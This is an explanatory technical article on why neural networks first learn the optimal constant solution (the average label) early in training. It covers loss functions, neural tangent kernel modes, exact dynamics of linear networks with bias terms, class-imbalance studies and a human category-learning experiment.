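# Why Neural Networks Learn the Average Output First, and How Much of This Comes from Architecture

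## Background: constant predictions, loss functions and learning speeds

Early in training, many neural networks give nearly the same answer to every input, close to the average of the correct answers in the training data. Their outputs come to depend on the input only later. A network learning to recognise handwritten digits may at first give every image about the same ten probabilities, in proportion to how often each digit occurs. *Early learning of the optimal constant solution in neural networks and humans* (Rubruck, Bauer and colleagues, 2024) reports this pattern in simple linear networks, image classifiers and people. The paper traces it partly to architecture, meaning the way a network's layers and parameters fit together, and partly to correlations in the data. It is harder to determine how much architecture can explain apart from the data, the initial weights and the training method.

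### Supervised training

A neural network turns an input, such as the pixel values of an image, into an output, such as a probability for each possible label. Each layer multiplies the numbers it receives by a matrix of weights, adds a learnable constant called a bias term to each result, and usually applies an activation function, a fixed nonlinear function such as max(0, x). An output bias term, in the last layer, shifts the output by the same amount for every input. An input bias term is added earlier, before the hidden layer's output weights are applied, so its effect on the output also depends on those weights.

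A network's parameters are its weights and bias terms. Training starts from random weights, called the initial weights, and from bias terms that are usually zero.

Supervised training uses N examples, each consisting of an input xᵢ and its correct answer, the label yᵢ. A loss function L(f, y) gives the penalty for the output f when the label is y, and training aims to make the average penalty small. Gradient descent does this in steps. At each step it computes how the loss would change if each parameter changed slightly, then moves each parameter a little in the direction that lowers the loss.

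### The optimal constant solution

Suppose the network had to give one and the same output c to every example. The best choice is the c that minimises

(1/N) Σ L(c, yᵢ).

This c is the optimal constant solution (OCS), a name from *Deep Neural Networks Tend To Extrapolate Predictably* by Kang, Setlur and colleagues (2023). The problem of finding it is much older. David Poole and Alan Mackworth's textbook, in the section *7.2 Supervised Learning*, treats it as the simplest case of learning, with no input features, and shows that the best constant depends on the error measure.

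Under squared error, L = (c − y)², the derivative of the average loss is 2(c − ȳ), where ȳ is the mean label. This is zero only at c = ȳ, so the OCS is the mean.

When a network outputs probabilities, its cross-entropy loss on an example is minus the logarithm of the probability it gives the correct label. If a share q of binary labels are 1 and the network always assigns probability p to a 1, the average loss is −q ln p − (1 − q) ln(1 − p). This is smallest at p = q, where its derivative is zero. With more than two classes, the best constant prediction likewise gives each class a probability equal to its share of the labels. Classifiers usually compute probabilities from unnormalised scores, and adding the same number to every score leaves the probabilities unchanged. Many constant score vectors are therefore optimal, but, as Kang and colleagues point out, they all produce the same distribution.

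Under absolute error, |c − y|, a small increase in c raises the penalty for every label below c and lowers it for every label above. The two effects cancel when half the labels lie on each side. The OCS is therefore the median, or any value between the two middle labels if N is even.

The choice of loss function can reverse the ranking of two forecasters. Gneiting (2009), in *Making and Evaluating Point Forecasts*, simulated 100,000 forecasts of a volatile asset price. One forecaster knew the process behind the prices and always gave the true conditional mean, while another predicted 0.05 every day. The constant forecaster had a slightly lower absolute error (0.96 against 0.97) but a clearly higher squared error (7.61 against 5.07).

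Now take a training set in which 80% of the labels are 1 and 20% are 0:

| Loss | OCS | Average loss at a constant 0.5 | Average loss at the OCS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Squared error | 0.8 (mean) | 0.25 | 0.16 |
| Cross-entropy | 0.8 (label frequency) | 0.693 | 0.500 |
| Absolute error | 1 (median) | 0.5 | 0.2 |

"Average output" is thus a loose phrase, because with absolute error the best constant is the majority label, not the average. In the cross-entropy row, a network lowers its loss from 0.693 to 0.500 nats (the unit that goes with natural logarithms) without using the input, by moving its output from 50% to 80%. To get below 0.500, the network must give different outputs for different examples.

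In very unbalanced data, nearly all the initial loss can be of this kind. A tutorial from the machine-learning library TensorFlow trains a small network to detect card fraud in 284,807 transactions, of which 492 (0.17%) are fraudulent. An even guess gives a loss of 0.693 nats, and the OCS gives about 0.013. The tutorial starts the output bias term at ln(492/284,315) = −6.36, so that the initial outputs centre on the true frequency. This lowered the measured starting loss from 0.409 to 0.009, which is below the OCS loss because the random initial weights already make the outputs differ a little between transactions. According to the tutorial, the network then doesn't need to spend its first few passes through the data learning that fraud is rare.

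In his 2019 guide *A Recipe for Training Neural Networks*, Andrej Karpathy recommends starting the final bias term at the mean of the target values. Otherwise the loss curve looks like a hockey stick, dropping steeply in the first iterations while the network is "basically just learning the bias". Practitioners saw the early OCS phase as a nuisance and tried to remove it before anyone had a theory of it.

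### Gradient flow and modes

As the steps of gradient descent become very small, the path of the parameters approaches a smooth curve, called gradient flow, that obeys the differential equation dθ/dt = −∇L(θ). Each parameter changes at a rate equal to minus the slope of the loss with respect to that parameter. *Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK* (2026) describes ordinary gradient descent as a step-by-step numerical approximation of gradient flow.

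The smallest example is a network whose only parameter is an output bias b. If the loss is half the mean squared error, gradient flow gives db/dt = ȳ − b, where ȳ is the mean label, so the distance from b to ȳ shrinks as e^(−t). With ȳ = 0.8 and b starting at zero, b is 0.51 at t = 1 and 0.76 at t = 3. Gradient descent with a step size of 0.1 reaches 0.52 after ten steps, close to the gradient flow value at t = 1.

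A real network has one output for each training example, and these outputs don't change independently because they all depend on the same parameters. But we can write the list of outputs as a sum of patterns that do change independently. Each pattern is called a mode and has its own learning speed. In the simplest case, with two examples, the patterns are the average of the two outputs and half their difference. For example, outputs of 0.9 and 0.5 are 0.7 plus and minus 0.2. The 0.7 belongs to the constant mode, which takes the same value on every training example.

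Labels split in the same way, and their constant part is the mean label, which is the OCS under squared error. A network therefore goes through an early OCS phase if its constant mode nearly reaches its target while the other modes are still close to zero.

### The neural tangent kernel

Jacot, Gabriel and Hongler (2018), in *Neural Tangent Kernel*, defined the quantity that sets these speeds. For two examples i and j, the neural tangent kernel (NTK) is

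Kᵢⱼ = Σₚ (∂fᵢ/∂θₚ)(∂fⱼ/∂θₚ),

a sum over all parameters. It is large when the same parameters push both outputs in the same direction, so it measures how far a training step on example j also changes the output on example i. Under gradient flow on half the summed squared error, each parameter moves at the rate Σⱼ (yⱼ − fⱼ) ∂fⱼ/∂θₚ. The chain rule turns this into an equation for the outputs alone:

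dfᵢ/dt = Σⱼ Kᵢⱼ (yⱼ − fⱼ).

The rate of change of the outputs equals the kernel K times the error. An eigenvector of K is a pattern that K only stretches, and its eigenvalue κ is the factor of stretching. If K stays fixed during training, its eigenvectors are the modes. *Topological Neural Tangent Kernel* (2026) states that if all the network's outputs start at zero, each mode has covered the fraction 1 − e^(−κt) of the way to its target by time t.

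For two examples with labels 1 and 0, and a kernel with 1 on the diagonal and 0.9 off it, the constant mode has eigenvalue 1 + 0.9 = 1.9 and the difference mode has 1 − 0.9 = 0.1. The labels contain equal amounts of each mode, an average of 0.5 and a half-difference of 0.5, so any difference in how fast the modes are learned must come from the kernel. At the start both outputs are 0 and the errors are 1 and 0. The first output therefore rises at rate 1 and the second at rate 0.9, even though the second is already correct. At t = 1.6 the outputs are 0.55 and 0.40, both near the mean label. It takes until about t = 30 for the first output to reach 0.975 and the second to fall back to 0.025.

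If the off-diagonal entries are 0 instead of 0.9, both eigenvalues are 1. The first output then rises directly to 1, the second does not change, and there is no early OCS phase. If the entries are negative, gradient descent learns the difference between the outputs before their average. The preference for constants therefore comes from the overlap between examples, not from gradient descent itself.

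That overlap can be very large on real images. Jacot and colleagues computed the leading modes for 512 images from MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, using a network 10,000 units wide. The leading mode was almost constant across the digits. Its eigenvalue was 0.0457, about 42 times the next one, 0.00108. At those speeds, when the nearly constant mode is 95% learned, the next mode is about 7% learned. The gap between the eigenvalues also depended on the architecture. It became about ten times bigger when they raised the factor that scales the bias terms' influence from 0.1 to 1.0.

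Strictly, the kernel stays fixed only in the limit of infinitely wide layers. In that limit, according to *Eigenvalue distribution of the Neural Tangent Kernel in the quadratic scaling* (2025), it depends only on the network's architecture and initialisation. The kernel here is the rule that assigns a number to any pair of inputs. The eigenvalues belong to the matrix that this rule produces on a particular training set, so they also depend on the inputs in that set, but not on the labels. With cross-entropy, the error is the label minus the predicted probability, which is not a linear function of the network's scores, so the modes no longer separate exactly.

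In narrower networks the speeds themselves change during training. Deep linear networks, stacks of weight matrices without activation functions, are the case where the mathematics remains exact. Saxe, McClelland and Ganguli (2013), in *Exact solutions to the nonlinear dynamics of learning*, solved a two-layer version for uncorrelated inputs and suitably aligned initial weights, and found that the solution also approximates training from small random weights well. Each mode has a strength s, the correlation between a pattern in the inputs and a pattern in the labels. Its current size u follows

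du/dt = 2u(s − u),

with time in units of the inverse learning rate. Because u appears as a factor on the right, a mode that starts small grows slowly, then fast, then levels off at s. The learning time is roughly proportional to 1/s.

Two layers separate the modes more sharply than a fixed kernel does. If two modes of strength 4 and 1 both start at 0.001, the weaker is at less than 1% of its final size when the stronger reaches half of its own. With fixed exponential speeds in the same four-to-one ratio, the weaker would already be at 16%. In the solutions that Rubruck and colleagues use, the speed of a mode depends only on the inputs in a single-layer linear network, but on the correlation between inputs and labels in a two-layer one.

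### Three separate questions

That networks learn the average first is really three claims, and they need different explanations.

The labels and the loss determine which constant the networks learn, because the formula for the OCS doesn't involve the network. Kang and colleagues trained some classifiers under squared error to predict a reward for each possible choice: +1 for the correct class, −4 for a wrong one and 0 for abstaining. With ten equally common classes, the OCS is −3.5 for every class and 0 for abstaining, whatever the network. Architecture can at most prevent a network from outputting this constant. For example, a linear network without bias terms always outputs 0 when its input is 0.

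A fast constant mode does not by itself explain why the outputs hardly differ between inputs at first. In the two-example case above, let the outputs start at 0.9 and −0.9 instead of zero. By t = 1.6 their average is again close to 0.5, but the outputs are 1.32 and −0.36, because the slow difference mode has kept most of its initial value. Real networks can also start with widely different outputs. In the TensorFlow example, before the output bias was adjusted, the untrained network gave ten transactions fraud probabilities from 0.16 to 0.73. The explanation must therefore also cover the initial weights and how the architecture uses them.

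A network learns the constant part of the target first when it learns that part faster than the rest, which is not always the case. *Early learning in large residual networks* (2026) analyses networks in which each layer adds a correction to its input. If a quantity φ₀ in the model is non-zero, training starts with the constant part. If φ₀ is zero, the output has no constant part, and the network learns the linear part first. Architecture could affect both this order and how similar early outputs are, but in both cases the inputs and initial weights enter the same equations.

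## Evidence that image classifiers and people learn the average first

Three signs would show that a network goes through an early OCS phase. First, its outputs change during training but stay nearly the same for every input. Second, its errors follow the pattern the OCS would produce, so common labels get high values even for inputs they don't belong to. Third, the distance between its outputs and the OCS falls towards zero, then rises again once the outputs start to depend on the input. Rubruck and colleagues looked for all three in linear networks and image classifiers, and for the second in people.

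### Average outputs and individual outputs

The strength of the third sign as evidence depends on how distance is measured. For two inputs with labels 1 and 0, the OCS under squared error is 0.5. A network that outputs 0.5 for both is at the OCS, but a fully trained network outputs 1 and 0, which also average 0.5. The distance between the average output and the OCS is therefore zero for both networks. Averaging each output's distance from the OCS instead gives 0 for the first network and 0.5 for the second.

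The same holds for any dataset, because a network that fits its training labels perfectly has a mean output equal to the mean label. A mean output near the OCS shows only that the network has learned the constant part of the target. An early OCS phase also requires each individual output to be near the OCS.

Published training curves often show only averages. For example, Pellegrino, Szczecina and Fieguth (2025), in *Effects of Initialization Biases on Deep Neural Network Training Dynamics*, found that early in training, a large image classifier's average probabilities moved to about 0.1 for each of ten equally common classes. However, confident guesses that are right one time in ten would give the same averages.

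Balanced classes cause a different problem. With ten equally common classes, the OCS assigns each a probability of 0.1, and an untrained classifier whose scores are all close to zero already predicts roughly that. Its loss starts at about ln 10 = 2.30 nats, the loss at the OCS. Because there is no initial drop to observe, the network can appear to skip the phase it started in, so a good test needs labels with unequal frequencies.

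### Image classifiers with bias terms

Rubruck and colleagues used a task with eight inputs, each of which goes with three labels. The labels form a hierarchy of the kind that psychologists have long used to study how people learn categories. Several inputs share each label at the top, and fewer share the labels further down. The simplest tree of this shape has two labels at the top, four in the middle and eight at the bottom:

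| Level | Labels | Inputs that share each label | Output at the OCS | Correct-rejection score at the OCS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top | 2 | 4 of 8 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Middle | 4 | 2 of 8 | 0.25 | 0.75 |
| Bottom | 8 | 1 of 8 | 0.125 | 0.875 |

The last column uses the paper's measure of error patterns. For one input and one level of the hierarchy, the correct-rejection score is

Σⱼ (1 − ŷⱼ)(1 − yⱼ) / Σⱼ (1 − yⱼ),

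where the sums run over the labels at that level, ŷⱼ is the network's output for label j, and yⱼ is 1 if the label applies and 0 if it doesn't. Labels that apply drop out of both sums. The score is therefore the average of 1 − ŷ over the labels that do not apply. It equals 1 if the network gives all of these an output of zero, and it falls as their outputs rise. A network that starts with outputs near zero has a score near 1 at every level. If it then moves to the OCS, the score has to fall, and it falls furthest at the top, where the labels are commonest.

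For the image version of the task, the researchers replaced the eight abstract inputs with eight randomly chosen MNIST digit classes and kept the hierarchical labels. They trained a convolutional network, a type of image classifier that applies the same small filters at every position in the picture. It had three convolutional layers with 32, 64 and 96 filters, followed by two ordinary layers with 512 and 256 units. Its activation function was max(0, x), and all bias terms started at zero. The researchers used squared error loss and batches of 16 images. They chose a small learning rate, 0.0001, to examine the start of training closely, and repeated the experiment with ten random seeds.

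All three signs appeared. The output for a top-level label first rose by about the same amount for all inputs, and the responses separated only later. The correct-rejection scores approached the OCS value at each of the three levels. The distance to the OCS fell almost to zero before the network learned the full task. Linear networks with bias terms showed the same three signs on the abstract version of the task. Linear networks without bias terms also learned that version, but their correct-rejection scores did not move to the OCS values, so the early phase is not necessary for learning the hierarchy.

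The strongest part of this evidence is the output curves, which show the response to each input separately, though only for one output unit. The distance curves are harder to interpret because it is unclear whether they average the outputs before measuring the distance or average the separate distances. The paper's main text refers to "sample-averaged network outputs", while captions in the appendix describe the mean distance of the responses. Only the mean of the separate distances can distinguish a constant network from a fully trained one.

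Rubruck and colleagues then raised the learning rate to 0.001 and varied the data and the loss. They first gave the same hierarchical labels to eight classes from CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs of animals and vehicles, and all three signs appeared again.

The next experiment had no hierarchy. The network had to tell two MNIST digits apart, and one occurred twice as often as the other, so the OCS was 2/3 for the common digit and 1/3 for the rare one. The outputs moved towards these values under both squared error and cross-entropy. The cross-entropy result is more surprising because the average outputs start fairly close to the OCS, as an untrained two-class network tends to give each class a probability of about one half. Moving from there to the OCS lowers the loss by only 0.057 nats, from 0.693 to 0.637, but the network made that move early in training.

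The last dataset was CelebA, a collection of celebrity photographs with 40 yes-or-no labels for facial features. These labels were already unbalanced, since some features are much more common than others. With five seeds, the outputs again approached the OCS early in training under both losses. During this phase, a network tends too strongly to predict the most common features for every face, which the paper describes as a possible source of unfairness.

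For the two-digit task and CelebA, the paper reports only the distance to the OCS, so the evidence from them is weaker than from the hierarchical tasks. All these image experiments also used essentially the same small convolutional network, changing only its last layer. They show that the early OCS phase still occurs when the dataset or loss changes, but they provide much less evidence about whether it occurs in other architectures.

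### People

In the human version of the task, the eight inputs were kinds of planet and the labels were pictures of plants. On each trial, a participant saw a planet and pressed three buttons, each showing a plant. The participant then saw the right answer, and after any mistake had to repeat the trial until all three choices were correct. The buttons changed places every time, so remembering their positions did not help. Each plant chosen correctly on the first attempt earned a bonus point, and the bonuses came to about a third of the basic pay.

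Ten people trained for about an hour a day on three days. Each day had eight blocks of 22 trials. Sixteen of each day's 176 trials were controls that used an extra planet with its own plant, and the analysis excluded them.

People press buttons, but networks produce continuous values. To compare them, Rubruck and colleagues converted the networks' outputs into probabilities that strongly favored higher outputs, then used these to draw three different labels at random for each input. In the simplest tree above, a network exactly at the OCS would draw one of the two top-level labels first 46% of the time, compared with 14% for a random choice among all 14 labels.

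Random guessing gives the same rate of correct rejections at all three levels, so an early difference between the levels means the learner is not just guessing at random. In people, the top-level rate dropped early in training as they chose widely shared plants for planets that these plants did not belong to. Linear networks with bias terms and convolutional networks made the same kind of error, but linear networks without bias terms learned the task without this drop.

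The statistical test was an analysis of variance, which checks whether averages differ between conditions by more than random variation would explain. It compared the correct-rejection rates by day and by level:

| Effect | F statistic | p | Effect size (η²) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Day | F(2, 18) = 57.22 | < 0.0001 | 0.25 |
| Level of the hierarchy | F(2, 18) = 6.25 | 0.033 | 0.18 |
| Day and level together | F(4, 36) = 9.795 | 0.0056 | 0.042 |

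The rates changed from day to day and differed between levels, and the difference between levels depended on the day. Because the test used one average per day for each level, it cannot confirm a drop in the first few blocks. For that, the paper relies on the shape of the learning curves. A second group of 46 people, recruited online through Prolific, learned more slowly but showed the same pattern. This replication matters more than the p-values because the first group had only ten people.

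People might also favour the common plants on purpose. In the simplest tree, a top-level plant is right for half of the planets and a bottom-level plant for one in eight. A participant who has noticed this, but can't yet remember any particular planet, will earn the most by pressing the common ones. Deliberate guessing would lower the top-level rate just as gradual error correction would, so the button presses are consistent with either explanation.

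Rubruck and colleagues also acknowledge that their experiment cannot determine whether something like architecture or something in the stimuli caused the effect in people, since both bias terms and correlations between inputs can drive a network to the OCS. They suggest changing the correlations between the stimuli, or recording brain activity, to find out. They also note that the human curves look more like those of single-layer linear networks, where the drop is brief, than like those of deeper ones. They draw no firm conclusion from this because people and networks learn on such different timescales.

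In a follow-up study, *From simple to complex* (Rubruck, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), 87 people sorted pictures of bees into good and bad ones. Both people and small networks learned a simple one-feature rule before the full rule, but the study did not test for the OCS. Its sketch of the learning process starts with a learner who answers "good" and "bad" equally often. If the two labels are equally common, this learner is already at the OCS.

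### Early neglect of rare classes

Researchers who work with unequal class sizes had seen something similar before the OCS was named. If 80% of the labels are 1, a classifier at the OCS always picks class 1, so it gets every majority example right and every minority example wrong. A network that starts with mixed guesses should therefore get worse on the minority class before it improves.

Ye, Zhan and Chao (2021), in *Procrustean Training for Imbalanced Deep Learning*, reported that networks classify most examples of rare classes as common classes during the first epochs (passes through the training data). Francazi, Baity-Jesi and Lucchi (2022), in *A Theoretical Analysis of the Learning Dynamics under Class Imbalance*, called this the "minority initial drop". In one of their experiments, the majority class was 60 times as large as the minority class. Within the first epoch, accuracy rose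 to 100% on the majority class and fell to zero on the minority class. After about 200 epochs, the network had still not begun to learn the minority class. They saw the same pattern with other architectures and datasets, including some with more than two classes.

Mustapha, Hasan and colleagues (2026), in *On the Impact of Class Imbalance on the Learning Dynamics*, repeated the observation on 30 two-class datasets, using small networks with two to six hidden layers. Majority accuracy reached at least 99% within three epochs on all of them. Minority accuracy mostly fell to zero early on and recovered later. They also trained networks on three balanced datasets, each made from two species of iris, and these networks learned both classes at about the same pace. We would expect this from the OCS, which favours neither class when both are the same size.

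An early OCS phase would produce this drop in accuracy, but the drop doesn't show that the outputs were constant. Minority accuracy is zero whenever every output lies on the majority's side of 0.5, whether the network gives every example 0.8 or its outputs range from 0.55 to 0.99.

Two of the datasets that Mustapha and colleagues tested were exceptions. One, on two kinds of computer attack, had 110 majority examples for every minority example, but its classes were very well separated and the network learned both equally fast. The other, on proteins, was just as unbalanced but had more than 1,290 minority examples. The network learned its minority class more slowly, but again without an early collapse. For both datasets, the OCS gives the minority class a probability below 1%, so a network that stayed near the OCS for long would have had a minority accuracy of zero.

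Whether the phase is visible thus depends on both the label frequencies and how quickly the network learns to tell the inputs apart. The phase may still have occurred in these two datasets. Each batch contained between 1/100 and 1/32 of the data, so an epoch had 32 to 100 gradient steps, and a very short phase could have begun and ended between two measurements.

### Competition between classes

Francazi and colleagues explain the minority initial drop without mentioning constant outputs. They split the gradient of the loss into one part from the majority examples and one from the minority examples. Let α be the angle between the two parts, and let C be the length of the majority part divided by the length of the minority part. A small gradient step with learning rate η then changes the minority loss by about

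−η ‖g‖² (1 + C cos α),

where ‖g‖ is the length of the minority part. The minority loss falls only if 1 + C cos α is positive. If the two parts are equally long, this holds at every angle short of exact opposition. At the start of training, however, C is roughly the ratio of the class sizes. With a ratio of 60, the condition fails as soon as the angle exceeds about 91 degrees. Even a slight conflict between the classes is then enough to make the minority loss rise, and it keeps rising until the majority part of the gradient has become small.

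In the simplest case, a classifier whose only parameter is an output bias, this explanation and the one based on the OCS describe the same process. Raising the bias lowers the loss on every majority example and raises it on every minority example, so the two parts of the gradient point in opposite directions. If q is the majority's share of the data and p is the probability the classifier gives to the majority class, then under cross-entropy the majority part has length q(1 − p) and the minority part has length (1 − q)p. They cancel when p = q, which is the OCS. With 60 majority examples for each minority example, moving from p = 0.5 to the OCS lowers the average loss from 0.69 to 0.08 nats but raises the loss on a minority example from 0.69 to 4.11 nats.

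*On the Dynamics of Delayed Generalization in Linear Models* (2026) gives a heuristic argument for a similar result in a linear classifier with weights as well as a bias term. Early in training, the bias moves to ½ ln(A₊/A₋) regardless of its initial value, where A₊ and A₋ are the contributions of the two classes. This value is close to zero when the classes are balanced and otherwise favors the majority class.

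Image classifiers also appear to store class frequencies in their bias terms. *Learning Dynamics of Logits Debiasing for Long-Tailed Semi-Supervised Learning* (2026) found that the scores a classifier gives to a fixed baseline image match the class proportions in the training data, and that this match disappears without the bias term. This supports a role for architecture, although it concerns where the network stores the frequencies, not how early it learns them.

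Removing the imbalance might help decide between the two explanations, and Francazi and colleagues tried several ways to remove it. When they computed the gradient on the whole dataset and rescaled the two parts to the same length, the drop disappeared. Rescaling was not enough with small batches, because a small batch contains few minority examples and the direction of their gradient is noisier. Batches with equal numbers from each class always prevented the drop.

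However, both explanations predict these results. Using equal numbers of examples from each class in every batch changes the label frequencies that the network trains on, so with two classes the OCS becomes 50% for each and no longer favours the majority. Rescaling has a similar effect in the example with a single bias term, because the two rescaled parts cancel exactly and nothing moves the output towards the label frequencies.

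A better test would use classes of equal size but unequal difficulty. Francazi and colleagues note that the drop depends on the lengths of the gradients and only indirectly on the numbers of examples, so a difference in difficulty could have the same effect as a difference in size. The OCS has equal outputs for equally large classes, whatever their difficulty, so it would not explain an early preference for one of them in a network that started without any. Rubruck and colleagues present their account as an addition to the work on competing classes. They solve a small linear example in which one of two inputs occurs twice as often as the other, and the OCS pushes early predictions towards the more common one.

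### Neglect that outlasts the constant phase

A network can also keep misclassifying a rare class long after its outputs have begun to depend on the input. In *When majority rules, minority loses*, Bachoc, Boustany and colleagues (2025) cut one of CIFAR-10's ten classes from 5,000 images to 50 and trained ResNet-18, a widely used 18-layer convolutional network. Accuracy on the small class stayed near zero for about 60 epochs and took almost four times as many epochs to reach 90% as accuracy on the whole training set. By the time overall accuracy reached 90%, the network could tell the nine large classes apart, so its outputs already depended on the input.

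Their explanation is that the small class contributes so little to the total loss that gradient descent follows nearly the same path as it would without that class. The 50 images have much influence only near the end of this path, when the gradient from the large classes has almost vanished. Bachoc and colleagues saw the same delay with XGBoost, a method that adds up many decision trees, so neural networks are not the only models that learn rare classes late.

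An experiment in *Why Loss Re-weighting Works If You Stop Early* (Zhao and Thrampoulidis, 2026) shows the order of events more clearly. The researchers trained a small convolutional network on four MNIST digits, two with 100 images each and two with 10 each. By step 40 the network could tell the two common digits apart. By step 150 it separated common digits from rare ones, and at step 183 it could also tell the rare digits apart. When the researchers gave rare digits more weight in the loss, the network had made balanced progress on all these distinctions by step 70.

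To explain this order, Zhao and Thrampoulidis use a simplified model in which every training example has its own freely adjustable features. The model behaves like a two-layer linear network without bias terms, trained on inputs that have nothing in common. As in the deep linear networks of Saxe and colleagues, the time needed to learn each mode is inversely proportional to its strength. In this experiment, the difference between the common classes is about 3.2 times as strong as the difference between the rare ones, a factor equal to the square root of the ratio of class sizes.

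The model reproduces the neglect of rare classes without an early OCS phase. Its outputs start near zero, and it first learns the difference between the two common classes while its outputs for the rare ones stay near zero. It never gives all examples the same output. The real network may have passed through a constant phase before step 40, but the fact that it learned the rare digits late is not evidence that it did.

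## Why bias terms make a linear network learn the average first

Unlike the simplified model of Zhao and Thrampoulidis, a linear network with bias terms can go through a clear early OCS phase. Its training equations have exact solutions, so we can work out by hand how the bias term produces this phase and affects the order of learning. The phase also depends on where the bias term is placed, how many layers the network has, and how large the inputs are.

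### A bias term as an extra input

A linear network with one hidden layer and an input bias term computes

ŷ = W²(W¹x + b),

where x is the input, W¹ and W² are the weight matrices (the superscripts number the layers) and b is the bias term. Rubruck and colleagues rewrite this by adding a 1 at the top of every input vector and attaching b to W¹ as an extra column. The longer matrix times the longer vector is again W¹x + b. Gradient descent changes the new column by the same rule as the others, so the rewritten network also trains in the same way. A bias term is therefore a weight on an input feature that equals 1 in every example.

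The constant feature of 1 makes all examples more alike. If the columns of a matrix X are the N training inputs, the entries of XᵀX are the dot products between inputs, which measure how similar they are. The constant feature adds 1 to every entry, which is the same as adding a matrix of ones. That matrix multiplies the constant pattern by N and turns any pattern that sums to zero into zeros. So if the constant pattern was already an eigenvector of XᵀX, its eigenvalue rises by N and the other eigenvalues don't change. This effect doesn't depend on the current value of b, so it occurs even when b starts at zero.

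A feature with the constant value c would add c²N to the eigenvalue instead of N. An ordinary bias term is equivalent to a feature of size 1, which may be large or small compared with the other inputs, depending on the scale of the data.

### Exact solutions for one and two layers

Under squared error, a linear network's training depends on the data only through the input correlation matrix Σˣ = XXᵀ/N and the matrix Σʸˣ = YXᵀ/N, where the columns of Y are the labels. A singular value decomposition splits Σʸˣ into modes, each linking an input pattern to a label pattern with strength s. The eigenvalue λ of Σˣ for the same input pattern measures how strongly that pattern is present in the inputs.

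In a single-layer network, ŷ = Wx, gradient flow on half the mean squared error gives dW/dt = Σʸˣ − WΣˣ. For a single mode of size u, this becomes du/dt = s − λu. Starting from zero, the solution is

u(t) = (s/λ)(1 − e^(−λt)).

In *A mathematical theory of semantic development in deep neural networks*, Saxe, McClelland and Ganguli (2018) derived this curve for uncorrelated inputs of equal size, where λ is the same for every mode. λ alone sets how fast a mode is learned, and the strength s affects only its final value.

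With two layers, let a be the size of the mode in the first layer and c its size in the second, so that u = ac. Then

da/dt = c(s − λac) and dc/dt = a(s − λac).

Each layer's growth is proportional to the other layer's weight. The difference a² − c² never changes, as Saxe and colleagues showed in their 2013 paper, because both squares grow at the same rate. Weights that start equal therefore stay equal, and the two equations combine into du/dt = 2u(s − λu). From a starting size u₀, the solution is

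u(t) = (s/λ) / (1 + (s/(λu₀) − 1)e^(−2st)).

The speed is now 2s. If u is exactly zero, nothing moves, but this resting point is unstable and any small positive u grows.

These formulas treat each mode separately, which requires, among other things, that the initial weights line up with the modes. Small random weights come close enough in practice. When Saxe and colleagues tested the formula on 32 uncorrelated inputs, it roughly fitted even a network with a nonlinear activation function, although they warn that this probably depends on the task. *Make Haste Slowly* (2025), a theory of networks with the activation function max(0, x), still builds on solutions for linear modules of this kind.

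Second, XᵀX and YᵀY must have the same eigenvectors. Adding a bias term changes XᵀX and could break this condition. Rubruck and colleagues point out that the condition still holds if the constant pattern is already an eigenvector of both matrices, as it is in their task.

### The eight-input task

In the linear version of the eight-input task, every input is a vector with a single 1 in its own position, so no two inputs share a nonzero entry. XᵀX is therefore the identity matrix, whose eigenvalues are all 1. A bias term raises the eigenvalue of the constant pattern to 1 + 8 = 9.

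Each entry of YᵀY is the number of labels that two inputs share. In the simplest tree, which has 2, 4 and 8 labels at its three levels, an input shares 3 labels with itself, 2 with its nearest neighbour, 1 with each of two others and none with the remaining four. The constant pattern therefore has eigenvalue 3 + 2 + 1 + 1 = 7. The pattern that is +1 on one half of the tree and −1 on the other has the same eigenvalue, because inputs in different halves share no labels.

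The strength of each mode is the square root of the product of its two eigenvalues, divided by N = 8:

| Mode | How many | Label eigenvalue | Strength without bias term | Strength with input bias term |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant | 1 | 7 | 0.33 | 0.99 |
| Top split (half against half) | 1 | 7 | 0.33 | 0.33 |
| Middle splits (pair against pair) | 2 | 3 | 0.22 | 0.22 |
| Bottom splits (input against input) | 4 | 1 | 0.125 | 0.125 |

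With the bias term, the constant mode is three times as strong as the next one. Suppose every mode in a two-layer network starts at 0.001. At t = 4.9, the network has learned 95% of the constant mode and less than 1% of the top split. The output for a top-level label is then 0.48 for the four inputs that have the label and 0.47 for the four that don't, so all eight outputs are close to the OCS value of 0.5. The top split reaches half its final size only at t = 11.9.

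Without the bias term, the constant mode and the top split have equal strengths and grow together. When both have reached a fraction f of their final values, the output for a top-level label is ½f + ½f = f for the inputs that have the label and ½f − ½f = 0 for the others. This explains why Rubruck and colleagues saw no drop in top-level correct rejections in linear networks without bias terms. Such a network does make temporary mistakes on the lower levels, but it only confuses inputs from the same half of the tree.

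A single-layer network with a bias term has a shorter and less distinct phase. Its constant mode is learned at speed 9/8 and all the others at speed 1/8. The other modes start at full speed immediately, so the phase is less distinct even though this nine-to-one ratio is larger than the three-to-one ratio of strengths in the two-layer network. By the time the constant mode is 95% learned, at t = 2.7, the others are already 28% learned, and the top-level outputs for the two groups of inputs are 0.62 and 0.33. With two layers, the weaker modes first have to grow from small starting values, which gives the constant mode time to finish.

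### A general theorem and its premises

Rubruck and colleagues prove a more general result in Theorem 1. Suppose the constant pattern is an eigenvector of both XᵀX and YᵀY, both matrices have only positive entries, and no other pattern shares the constant pattern's eigenvalue. Then the constant mode is the strongest mode of Σʸˣ, and a two-layer network that starts from small weights learns it first.

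The eigenvector premise means that all rows of each matrix have the same sum. In other words, every example is equally similar to the dataset as a whole. When the premise holds, the mean input x̄ and the mean label ȳ form a mode. To see this, write x̄ as X times a vector of ones, divided by N. If the constant pattern has eigenvalue r in XᵀX, then

Σʸˣx̄ = (r/N)ȳ.

What this mode adds to the output is therefore always a multiple of ȳ, the OCS under squared error.

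By the Perron–Frobenius theorem, a matrix with only positive entries has one largest eigenvalue, and only the eigenvector for that eigenvalue has entries that all share the same sign. The constant pattern is an eigenvector whose entries are all equal, so it has the largest eigenvalue and comes ahead of the other modes.

When all rows have the same sum r, a short argument gives the same result. Let m be the largest absolute value among an eigenvector's entries. Multiplying the eigenvector by the matrix replaces each entry with a weighted sum of all the entries, with nonnegative weights that add up to r. No entry of the result can exceed rm in absolute value, so no eigenvalue can exceed r. An eigenvalue equals r only if all the entries with positive weight in the sum have the same value. If every weight is positive, the whole eigenvector must be constant. If some weights are zero, the eigenvector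 can take a different value on the examples those weights leave out, so several different eigenvectors can share the eigenvalue r.

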